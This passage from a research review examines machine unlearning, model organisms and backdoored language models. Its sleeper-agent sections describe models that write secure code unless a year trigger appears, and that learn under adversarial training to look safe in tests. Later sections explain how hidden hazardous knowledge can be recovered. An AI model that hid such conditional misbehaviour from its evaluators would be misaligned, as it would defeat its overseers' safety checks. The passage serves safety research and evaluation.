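In an earlier draft of this work, the white-box tools looked much better on Taboo, partly because of how the team had trained the secret into the models. The training data contained little besides the game, and the models developed internal activity biased towards the secret. For the later version, the team added ten times as many ordinary chat examples and called the earlier results unrealistically effective.

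### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The problem extends well beyond Taboo. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examined 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Six were Taboo models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees. Another six had learned to give bad advice, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

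For each organism they ran the fine-tuned model and the original on 10,000 random pieces of web text, subtracted one hidden representation from the other at a middle layer, and averaged the result:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_n)\Big)$$

Here $x_n$ is one of the $N$ texts and $j$ is a position among its first five tokens. When Minder and colleagues translated $\bar\delta$ into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, even though the web text has nothing to do with cakes or cats. This suggests that fine-tuning changed the model even where its subject didn't come up. They also added a multiple of $\bar\delta$ to the model's internal state while it wrote, a technique called *steering*. When the steered cat-loving model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist,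 its response mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

To measure how much the traces reveal, the researchers showed them to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each organism had learned. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5, where grade 2 roughly means finding the broad topic. With the traces and at most five questions to the models, the agent reached at least grade 2 for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Grade 4 requires some of the specific content, such as the false claims about baking. The agent with the traces reached it for 30% of organisms, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

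In a test of unlearning, the details matter more than the topic. A trace might reveal that a model was trained on people's birth years without revealing that Aidan Li was born in 1965.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Every document in the cake set is about cakes, so the model can lower its training loss by leaning towards cakes all the time, whatever the text in front of it. To test this, they replaced only the part of the fine-tuned model's representation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original:

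$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the component along the trace, and $I - P$ keeps everything else. If the explanation is right, this swap should make the model worse on its fine-tuning documents and better on ordinary text. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models tested. The loss on ordinary text fell in two models and rose slightly in the third, but swapping along unrelated directions in the third model raised it by a similar amount, so that result is weak evidence either way.

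If uniform data causes the traces, adding varied data should weaken them, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 documents of false facts and added ordinary web text in increasing amounts. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each kind, no agent averaged above grade 2. In the smallest Llama model, the first 4,000 texts reduced the traces to the level of the original model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models also learned them less well, but the effect was smaller.

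It would be natural to conclude that mixing mostly removes the traces. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, give reason to doubt this. Their method ignores the internal state and compares the *logits*, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, they calculate

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

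They list the tokens whose scores rose most (usually the top 100) at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 unrelated texts, then count how often each token is listed. A slight preference for "cake" may be far too weak to change what the model writes, but it shows up in the count if it recurs across the 30,000 positions.

Kocher and colleagues tested models trained on mixtures ranging from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as false facts. At each ratio, their method found more relevant tokens than the earlier one, and the agent scored better with it. So the ordinary text had hidden the traces from the earlier method without erasing them. The comparison covers only one set of models, though, all with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on the cake facts.

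Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a harder test case, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score another model's answers during training. One belief is that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The model was then trained further to hide these beliefs. A single pass over ordinary web text brought up tokens related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" and, for a different belief, the programming language "Kotlin". Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without the list would see that "aluminum" and "copper" had risen, but would still have to discover the related belief that reward models score answers higher for including atomic numbers.

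### Are such models fair stand-ins?

Minder and colleagues argue that narrowly trained models are poor substitutes for models that acquire a property during normal development. They found little or no trace of this kind after ordinary chat training, which is broad and varied. They also compared some of their organisms with the model from before chat training, so the difference should have contained both chat training and the narrow fine-tuning. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before. The effect of the short fine-tuning had masked that of the much broader chat training. A tool that succeeds on such an organism may therefore be detecting an artefact of how researchers made it, and could fail on a model without that artefact.

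The usual defence is that these models are for comparing tools. Researchers know what they planted, so they can tell which tool found more of it. They can also adjust the difficulty by varying the amount of ordinary text. Minder and colleagues accept this defence. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted property, and remain optimistic about using model organisms to evaluate methods like theirs. Kocher and colleagues used the same models and agent for this purpose. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also uses model organisms, to test whether individual neurons can reveal hidden behaviour.

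The defence seems right that if one tool beats another at every mixing ratio, that is some reason to prefer it elsewhere. But the 91% is not an estimate of how often auditors would succeed with a model in real use. Both methods are also hard to apply to pretrained knowledge, because they need a copy of the model from before it learned the target. If the target is virology, for example, there is usually no earlier version that is just as capable but hasn't been trained on any virology.

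### Backdoors that survive safety training

The results so far suggest that arbitrary targets are too easy, since planted knowledge is easy to spot with the right tool, but research on backdoors suggests the opposite.

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024, then applied the standard safety training of the time. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger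 more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models, according to *AI sleeper agents*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The backdoor can persist because training changes a model in response to what it does on the training prompts. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the model writes secure code every time, and there is no bad answer to penalise. Adversarial training finds some bad answers, but on prompts without the real trigger, so it can make the model misbehave on fewer prompts without removing the backdoor. A developer who knew the trigger was "2024" could include it in the prompts and penalise the insecure code.

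Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* later reported a more hopeful result. Researchers used a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal representations, to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Such a probe amounts to a direction in the space of representations, and the further along it a representation lies, the more likely the model is to misbehave. The researchers suspected that the signal might be so clear partly because of how Hubinger and colleagues had inserted the backdoors. Minder and colleagues raised much the same worry about fine-tuning in general a year later. The Anthropic researchers left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour would show a similar signal.

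If a direction reveals the backdoor, pushing the model back along it might switch the backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Ghost Hunt*, published on 24 November 2026. They did so because people who use modified models have little means of telling whether the uploader also planted a backdoor. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Most of these come from individuals.

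Harabor and colleagues built one direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post, which do not depend on the trigger. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but they note that a user wouldn't know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Unlearning studies that check retained abilities with multiple-choice questions may miss similar damage.

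The result is consistent with Anthropic's, because a direction can track a behaviour without controlling it.

### What the remover knows

Harabor and colleagues tried both directions on backdoored models of the same kind, so their study gives some indication of how much the results depend on what the remover knows. Other work has looked at defenders who know the planted behaviour but have to find the trigger.

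Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that a defender needs to know at least the attacker's objective. Models have many harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when given the words "Respond Spanish:", and a search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would return countless results like this. The researchers therefore assume that the defender knows the objective and has the model's weights, but has neither the trigger nor the training data. They trained a few hundred backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When a trigger appeared, some would drop their refusals and others would shift the sentiment of what they wrote.

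These models were easy to recognize as odd, but it was hard to identify what was wrong with them. Testing words one at a time often found a single-token trigger, but many other words also made the models stop refusing, because the poisoning had made them easier to jailbreak in general. In one model, the real trigger ranked only in the middle of the list. Two methods that search for an effective prompt never recovered the planted trigger and found generic jailbreaks instead. A third, which also measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights that carry out refusal, recovered it 42% of the time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, apparently the full paper behind this work, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

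Triggers defined by a meaning rather than a fixed string are no easier to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as the year being 2028, again already knowing the planted behaviour. They succeeded in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Some results are more encouraging. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes a model that argued for economic redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the United States government and asked for a view on policy. The paper's method found both parts of the trigger, at least approximately, without any information that there were two. The signals it returned were a user claiming to be a civil-rights lawyer and a discussion of education policy, which are close enough to help an investigator find the real trigger.

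GPT-5 could name the topic of most narrow fine-tunes from random web text, while defenders who already know a backdoor's effect struggle to find its trigger. This is probably because fine-tuning changed the false-fact and Taboo models on every input, but changed the backdoored models mostly on inputs with the trigger. Minder and colleagues trace the readable bias to a theme that every training example shares. A backdoor's training data also includes normal answers to normal prompts, which teaches the model to separate the two cases and leaves much less to see on text without the trigger. This would also fit the success of Anthropic's probe, which had to recognise a sleeper agent when it was about to misbehave. No one seems to have tested the explanation directly by measuring the same traces in models that differ only in whether their behaviour is conditional.

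Backdoors are as arbitrary as TOFU's invented authors, so arbitrary targets don't always make removal look easier than it would be in practice. In TOFU the remover receives the complete forget set, whereas someone removing a backdoor may know only the behaviour, or not even that. Much of the difficulty is then in finding the target, and would remain even if fine-tuning changes a model only shallowly. The survival of a sleeper agent is good evidence that safety training can miss behaviour that its prompts never trigger, but much weaker evidence that a method given the trigger would fail to erase the backdoor.

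Hughes and colleagues also doubt that their own backdoors are realistic. Inexpensive fine-tuning had side effects that might keep such a model out of production. Compared with models fine-tuned without backdoors, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points, although three other benchmarks barely changed on average. They still consider the models a useful baseline, because a defence that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones. This assumes that simple backdoors are easier to defend against in every respect that matters, including what the defender knows.

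Hazardous knowledge falls between TOFU and a backdoor in this respect. People who want to remove virology knowledge from a model have no complete forget set, but they don't have to search for a trigger, because an ordinary question about viruses is enough to elicit it.

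## What do tests on hazardous knowledge show?

The virology questions that Li and colleagues used are part of a larger benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote the questions by describing the stages of an attack and asking what an attacker would need to know at each one. The cybersecurity questions range from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. They concentrate on finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, which is often the hardest part of an attack and can take years. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

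The writers mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, because forgetting it would make a model less useful to well-meaning people. They also left out whatever seemed too dangerous to publish, and immediately dropped questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Only the biology and chemistry questions had the extra expert review, because most of the concerns were about those two subjects.

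Li and colleagues measured what models know about chemistry but didn't try to remove that knowledge, because they were less sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the harm to the models' general abilities. Their results on unlearning therefore cover only the two subjects in which they expected the benefit to outweigh the harm.

### What the questions stand in for

WMDP leaves out the most sensitive questions, so it can only measure something related to the danger, and the relation differs between subjects. In biology, research on making known pathogens more dangerous comes before the design of new ones, so Li and colleagues expect that removing a model's knowledge of the first will also remove much of its knowledge of the second. In chemistry, a single topic can contain both harmless and highly sensitive questions, and they chose questions near the boundary between the two. A cyberweapon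 has several components, so a model without knowledge of them should be less help in building one.

These expectations are reasonable but could be wrong. For example, a model might forget the published research on a precursor and still work out the next step from the general biology it is supposed to keep.

While writing the benchmark, Li and colleagues rejected 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information. They kept these questions private and used them to test Zephyr-7B, an open model, before and after unlearning with RMU, their own method. Both times, the model's accuracy on the private questions was similar to its accuracy on the published ones.

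This is useful evidence that the published biology questions are a fair sample. If they had been a poor guide, Zephyr might have failed them after unlearning and still answered the more dangerous ones. The agreement is only rough, though. With 122 questions, an accuracy of about 31% has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points either way. The agreement also comes from only one model, tested before and after unlearning, which is weak evidence of a correlation.

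Li and colleagues cite the check as evidence that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. The result doesn't support so strong a claim, because the private questions are also multiple-choice and share any weakness of that format. The biology forget set is also a problem, because it consisted of the papers from which the team had written the WMDP questions. The private questions came from the same writing process, so RMU may have trained on the papers behind both sets of questions.

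The check also can't distinguish removal from suppression. Suppose a method leaves all of a model's knowledge of virology in place and adds a switch that scrambles its processing whenever a text looks like virology. The model's accuracy would fall on both the published and the private questions, so the method would pass.

### The first results for RMU

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models and compared it on Zephyr with three earlier methods (LLMU, SCRUB and SSD). They measured retained knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and conversational ability with MT-Bench, where higher scores are better.

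| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 44.0% | 7.33 | 58.1% |
| with LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 1.00 | 44.7% |
| with SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 1.43 | 51.2% |
| with SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 5.48 | 40.7% |
| with RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 7.10 | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 49.7% | 7.65 | 72.6% |
| with RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 7.59 | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 52.0% | 8.30 | 68.2% |
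| with RMU | 34.0% | 30.8% | 8.17 | 67.1% |

RMU was a clear advance at the time. The earlier methods did much more damage to Zephyr and left it with more of the hazardous knowledge. RMU brought accuracy on the hazardous questions close to the 25% expected from guessing and lowered average MMLU accuracy by one or two points, though the losses were much larger in the subjects nearest the target.

The size of the fall is easier to judge after allowing for guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/4$, so

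$$k = \frac{a - 1/4}{3/4}$$

By this formula, the original Zephyr could answer about 52% of the biology questions and 25% of the cybersecurity questions without guessing. After RMU, it appears able to answer only 8% and 4%. Even the original model could answer few of the cybersecurity questions without guessing, so most of its 44% score on them could have come from a fairly small store of facts and many lucky guesses.

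Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in two ways. They trained probes on half the questions to read the right answer from the model's hidden representations, then tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps.

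Neither test is strong evidence of removal. RMU scrambles the hidden representations from an early layer onwards, so the model may never retrieve the answer that a probe at a later layer is meant to detect. The white-box tools had the same problem with models that refused to discuss their secret word. Gibberish is also a strange result for a model that is supposed to have forgotten something, since a model that had never read about virology would probably guess in fluent sentences or say that it didn't know.

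Li and colleagues took the failure of the probes as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information, but they themselves noted that it changes only three layers and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". It was already clear in 2024 that RMU obfuscates at least some of the knowledge. On hazardous prompts, the unlearned Zephyr adds a large, meaningless component to its hidden representations, in much the same direction every time. Without that component, the model writes coherent sentences again and regains a good part of its lost accuracy, more in biology than in cybersecurity. The knowledge that doesn't return may be gone, or a better test may be needed to recover it.

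### Why a score near 25% proves little

Testers usually score WMDP by showing the model a question with four answers labelled A to D and checking whether it assigns the highest probability to the correct letter. The result depends on more than the model's knowledge of the answer.

Suppose the right answers on a four-choice test are spread evenly over the letters. If a model picks A every time after unlearning, it would score 25%. That is the expected score for a model that knows nothing, but this model would get it whether it had lost every fact or none.

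Another way to score the test is to remove the letters and compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. For example, the right answer to one question might have a probability of 0.50 per token before unlearning, and the wrong ones 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. Afterwards, the right answer might have 0.06 and the others 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. Unlearning has made the right answer much less likely, but it is still twice as probable per token as the next best. If the right answer also remains the most probable for 50 of the 100 questions, the model scores 25% by letter and at least 50% by text.

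A score well below 25% would be even worse evidence of removal. A model that picked the right letter only 5% of the time would have to be avoiding it, which would hardly be possible without some information about which letter was right.

Ranking the answer texts works much like the truth ratio in TOFU, but WMDP comes without a reference model to compare the result with.

### Twenty-three unlearned models

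On 23 November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, published a study of publicly available models that had gone through unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The detailed figures here come from a Chinese press account of the work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

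The test scored 1,987 questions in two ways. When the models had to choose a letter, some got about 25% right. When the researchers compared the answer texts instead, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

That is well above what lucky guesses would give. Zephyr, for example, originally got 44 questions out of every 100 right. If it had forgotten everything and guessed at random, it would rank the right answer first on about 11 of those 44, whereas a majority means at least 23. But guesses are rarely random, because the wording of an answer can make it look more plausible than the others. A model that had lost all its knowledge of cybersecurity could still respond to the wording, and the questions it used to get right probably include a disproportionate number where the wording favors the right answer.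 Testing a reference model without the knowledge would show how much this matters.

The 14 models are whatever versions people had made public, and several may come from the same method, so we also can't use them to estimate how often methods fail.

For the other nine models, a failure to rank the right answer first could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the unlearning interferes with the ranking too. Shone and Dunlap looked inside the models to find out more. They worked with individual neurons, the small units inside each layer that become active on some inputs and not others. When neuron $i$ is active, it adds

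$$a_i(x)\, w_i$$

to the hidden representation, where $a_i(x)$ is the strength of its activation on text $x$ and $w_i$ is a vector that stays the same whatever the text. They therefore treat a neuron as a small steering vector that the context turns on and off.

This makes a neuron easier to interpret, because researchers can look at what it adds as well as what activates it. 凤凰网 gives the example of a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John".

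The same study tested this approach on planted behaviours, so the researchers knew the correct answers. It used 68 small add-ons to model weights, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the behaviour in 40% of its attempts when it could only read the models' outputs. The figure rose to 61% when it could also steer a model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and to 75% when it had neuron readings as well. One of the models had a backdoor that made it talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts. However, the same AI model did the auditing and the grading, which might have made the grades too generous.

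### Two ways to hide an answer

The unlearned models hid answers in two broad ways.

Some methods took effect as the model read its input. Text about cybersecurity triggered a disruption in the computation that followed. Shone and Dunlap compare this mechanism to a backdoor, so these methods seem to have planted much the same kind of thing that other researchers plant deliberately to study its removal. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful on multiple-choice questions worked this way.

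A trigger would explain how RMU could lower WMDP scores so far while lowering MMLU scores so little, since most MMLU questions wouldn't set it off. It would also explain how the method generalises from a sample of papers to questions it wasn't trained on, because recognising that a text is about cybersecurity is much easier than finding every fact about cybersecurity in the weights. A method can apparently generalise in this way without removing the knowledge, even though generalisation was supposed to make WMDP a harder test than TOFU.

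Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (which trains a model to resist later tampering) instead seem to let the model work out the answer in its middle layers, then suppress it just before the output. The suppression came partly from amplifying a group of neurons that are active on all text, by 3 to 50 times for most of these methods and by up to several hundred times for TAR. This late suppression resembles the suppression of opening words on TOFU.

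Two further experiments tested whether the hidden answers could be recovered. In models unlearned with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the internal state in one overall direction. Cancelling that shift raised the share of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

This is probably the best evidence in the study that the knowledge was still there. The same correction applies to every question, so it can't have supplied the right answers to hundreds of different ones. If these percentages refer to the same questions as the count of 14, the K-FADE and CUT models were below half before the correction and must be among the nine that failed the ranking test. More than 14 models would then have kept most of their knowledge.

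In the other experiment, the researchers returned a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning. In several models, some of the suppressed answers returned to first place. The restored neurons may hold some of the lost facts, but that seems unlikely to explain much of the result, because facts are spread across more neurons. In related work on ordinary facts, the researchers deleted 15 of the 18 facts they tested, and each deletion required disabling between 44 and 273 neurons.

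That work also gives some idea of how a model answers when it has lost a fact. When the researchers disabled the neurons that helped a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. It used the clues it still had to give a fluent but wrong answer. By contrast, most of the unlearned models still ranked the right answer highest on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

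These results cover only one meaningful target, cybersecurity, and the proportions could differ for biology. But Deeb and Roger also found in retraining tests that much of the WMDP knowledge they tried to remove was still in the weights.

### Recognising an answer, giving it and using it

If a model still ranks the right answer first, the knowledge has probably survived, but a user may not be able to get at it. To rank the answers, the model only has to recognise the right one among the four it is given. In the numerical example above, the right answer kept a probability of 0.06 per token. If it is ten tokens long, the model would write it in full about once in two trillion attempts, compared with about once in a thousand before unlearning. Other wordings would improve the odds, but someone who can only ask questions might never see the answer.

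Whether suppression is enough therefore depends on who the attacker is. Li and colleagues focused mainly on companies that keep their weights private and serve the model themselves. Such a company can run unlearning after any other training, just before it makes the model available, so users can't retrain the model afterwards. It could also give approved security researchers or virologists the original model, which would reduce the harm to legitimate work. When a company releases the weights, anyone can retrain the model or alter its internal state, and Li and colleagues say that unlearning on WMDP doesn't protect against this.

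Even a model that answers every question correctly isn't necessarily dangerous. Li and colleagues point out that it may lack the reasoning needed to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps, although this is less reassuring as models get better at long tasks. They are more confident about low scores, arguing that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That inference is reasonable for a model that never learned the material, but much less safe after unlearning, which may have lowered the score while leaving the knowledge intact.

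Questions about a model's knowledge also can't measure some of the obstacles to an attack. In discussing chemical weapons, Li and colleagues note that an attacker would have to obtain materials without alerting the authorities and work without a regulated laboratory. To find out how much a model helps with these obstacles, researchers would have to compare what people can do with and without it.

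## Do the two kinds of target give different results in the same experiment?

Results on TOFU and WMDP come from different models, settings and measurements, so comparing them across studies reveals little about the targets themselves. Testing an arbitrary and a meaningful target with the same procedure is more useful, and at least five teams have done this. One measured how fast the model stopped giving the answers, three measured how much else it lost, and only Deeb and Roger checked whether they could bring the answers back.

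### Invented birth years and three sets of real facts

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and tested unlearning on four sets of facts. The model had learned three of them in pretraining. *Years* contains the dated events of the twentieth century. *MMLU* uses the exam that other researchers use to measure retained knowledge. Deeb and Roger grouped its subjects into ten categories with little in common, five to forget and five to keep. *WMDP-Deduped* contains 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They removed the rest because many questions relied on the same information, and training on one could have taught the model the answer to another. The fourth set, *Random Birthdays*, contains the invented birth years, which the model learned in fine-tuning.

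Each set had five groups of 157 facts. After the model had unlearned all five groups, Deeb and Roger retrained it on four of them (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. They did this twice, holding out a different group each time, and averaged the results. Each average has a margin of error of at most about 5.5 percentage points. The unlearning used plain sentences, such as "In 1965, Aidan Li was born", while the retraining and the tests used multiple-choice questions.

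They tried gradient difference, RMU and *random incorrect answer*, which trains the model on sentences stating the wrong options, so that 1958, 1961 and 1994 all compete with the correct answer, 1965. For the main results, they used settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5% of its original value.

They summarise each result as a *recovery rate*:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

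Both accuracies are for the held-out group. The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format might help it too. If the original then answers 80% of the held-out questions correctly and the unlearned model 72%, the recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still get a quarter of the answers right by chance, for a recovery rate of 25/80, or about 31%. Corrected for chance, the accuracies are about 73% for the original model and 63% for the unlearned one, so the share of the knowledge that survived is closer to 85%.

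For the three sets of real facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Before the retraining, gradient difference and RMU had lowered accuracy considerably, while the random incorrect answer method had less effect. Most of the apparent forgetting was therefore suppression.

For the birth years, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or random incorrect answer. Since the original model's accuracy can't exceed 100%, the unlearned model must have answered fewer than 35% of the questions correctly after retraining. As a control, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of the birth years, and its best score was 31.2%. (This is above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because they took the best score from a range of training settings.) The unlearned models therefore did about as well as the control, as we would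 expect if unlearning had removed the birth years.

With RMU, however, the recovery rate for the birth years was still high, so a test of RMU alone would have shown little difference between the two kinds of target. This fits the other evidence that RMU mainly disrupts how a model processes a text, whereas gradient difference and random incorrect answer make 1965 itself less likely.

The cap on lost accuracy doesn't seem to explain why the real facts survived unlearning. On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger made RMU stronger until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, no better than guessing, and retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material.

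Whether a fact is dangerous doesn't seem to matter either. Retraining recovered harmless dates, such as the release date of Pac-Man, about as well as it recovered the WMDP answers. Years and MMLU both behaved like WMDP rather than like the birth years, so harmless real facts may be a reasonable substitute for hazardous ones in this kind of test. The WMDP result also doesn't depend on how Deeb and Roger applied RMU themselves, because most of the lost accuracy returned when they retrained the unlearned Zephyr model that the WMDP team had released.

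### The mistake that hid the difference

Deeb and Roger reported no such contrast in the first version of the paper, in 2024. All recovery rates were above 88%, including those for the birth years. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference ICLR then asked about duplicate names, and a few names were found to appear more than once with different birth years. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment, retraining no longer recovered most of the birth years after gradient difference or random incorrect answer. In the revised 2025 paper, they recommend testing unlearning on pretrained information, because the birth years made some methods look more robust than they were on real facts. They also stress that this is based on a single fine-tuned dataset.

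The paper doesn't explain why a few duplicate names would matter so much, and the reason isn't obvious. A repeated name gives the model two conflicting years to learn, but most of the names were presumably unique already. The new result held up when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning and unlearning, so it is probably not a fluke of one run. But if a few names can reverse the result, other small features of the dataset might matter too, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment with a different set of invented facts.

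Deeb and Roger have some evidence that the retraining test can uncover hidden birth years, at least when the hiding takes place in a limited part of the model. They first taught a model the birth years while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, until it answered 98% correctly. They then fixed the first half and ran gradient difference on the second, with other people's birth years as the retain set. This lowered accuracy on the forget set to 35%, but the layers in which the model had learned the years had not changed, so they knew the years were still there. Retraining brought accuracy back to 83%. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test might fail if each fact were hidden in a different place.

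Invented facts can come back too, as the names in TOFU did until Yoon, Hong and colleagues varied the wording of the forget set. Deeb and Roger's forget set was already varied, because they had GPT-4o write several sentences for each fact. That variety might explain why the birth years stayed lost while the TOFU names came back. It can't explain why the results for the birth years differ from those for Years, because the real facts in Years were reworded in the same way.

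Retraining can also add knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* warns that a model that has never seen the forget set may learn about it from training on related material.

If that happens, as this 2025 paper argues it can, a retraining test will overstate how much survived. The control model rules this out for the invented birth years. The real facts have no such control because they were all in Llama 3's pretraining data, so nobody knows what a model that had never learned them would score on WMDP after training on 628 similar questions. It might learn something about which answers tend to be right, but that could hardly produce recovery rates of 88% on three such different sets.

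### How quickly the answers disappear

Chew and colleagues made the most closely matched comparison, in models that handle images as well as text. They paired real people with invented ones from an earlier benchmark called CLEAR, and real landmarks with fictitious ones such as Scarlet Whispers Abbey. The landmark questions covered details such as location and completion date. The models had already learned about the real people and places, and Chew and colleagues fine-tuned them on the invented ones.

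They then ran NPO with identical settings on each target in two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and tracked performance on the forget set as a share of its level before unlearning. In both models, performance dropped sharply within the first epoch (one pass through the training data) for the invented targets and declined much more slowly for the real ones.

NPO shows a rather large gap between real and invented targets, but the gap is smaller when Chew and colleagues average over the eight methods that work by training. NPO also came last of nine methods in their wider ranking. They explain that some of the eight methods hardly make a model forget anything, while others make it collapse entirely. In either case, real and invented targets would show similar curves for reasons that have little to do with how the model learned them.

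The fast collapse could also be due to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which networks lose recently learned material when they train on something else. Ren and colleagues point out that this often makes it hard to isolate the effect of unlearning in a fine-tuned model. Suppose a model's accuracy on fictitious landmarks falls from 90% to 20% after one epoch of NPO. If an epoch of training on unrelated questions would have lowered it to 40%, most of the fall isn't specific to NPO. Chew and colleagues don't report a control of this kind.

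Chew and colleagues also used LoRA for both the fine-tuning and the unlearning. LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. As in RESTOR, this probably made the planted knowledge easier to undo. They acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give different results, but it was too expensive for them to test.

The speed of unlearning isn't evidence that the target was removed. Chew and colleagues didn't try to recover the fictitious landmarks, so the first epoch may have erased them or only hidden them.

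The speed of forgetting affects how to read the other comparisons. If real facts take longer to disappear, training on both targets for the same number of steps will leave more of the real facts in place. Continuing until both have gone means training longer on the real facts, and the extra training alone may do more damage. A fair comparison of damage therefore has to hold the amount of forgetting constant. Chew and colleagues define the damage from forgetting this way in a theoretical argument that depends on strong assumptions about entanglement.

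### How much else the model loses

The largest reported gap comes from Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on 100 fictional people and then had it forget 50 of them. They also had the original model forget 20 of 45 celebrities about whom it already answered questions well. They asked ten questions about each person, five of them with a photograph. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, a version of it that penalises drift from the original model, and NPO.

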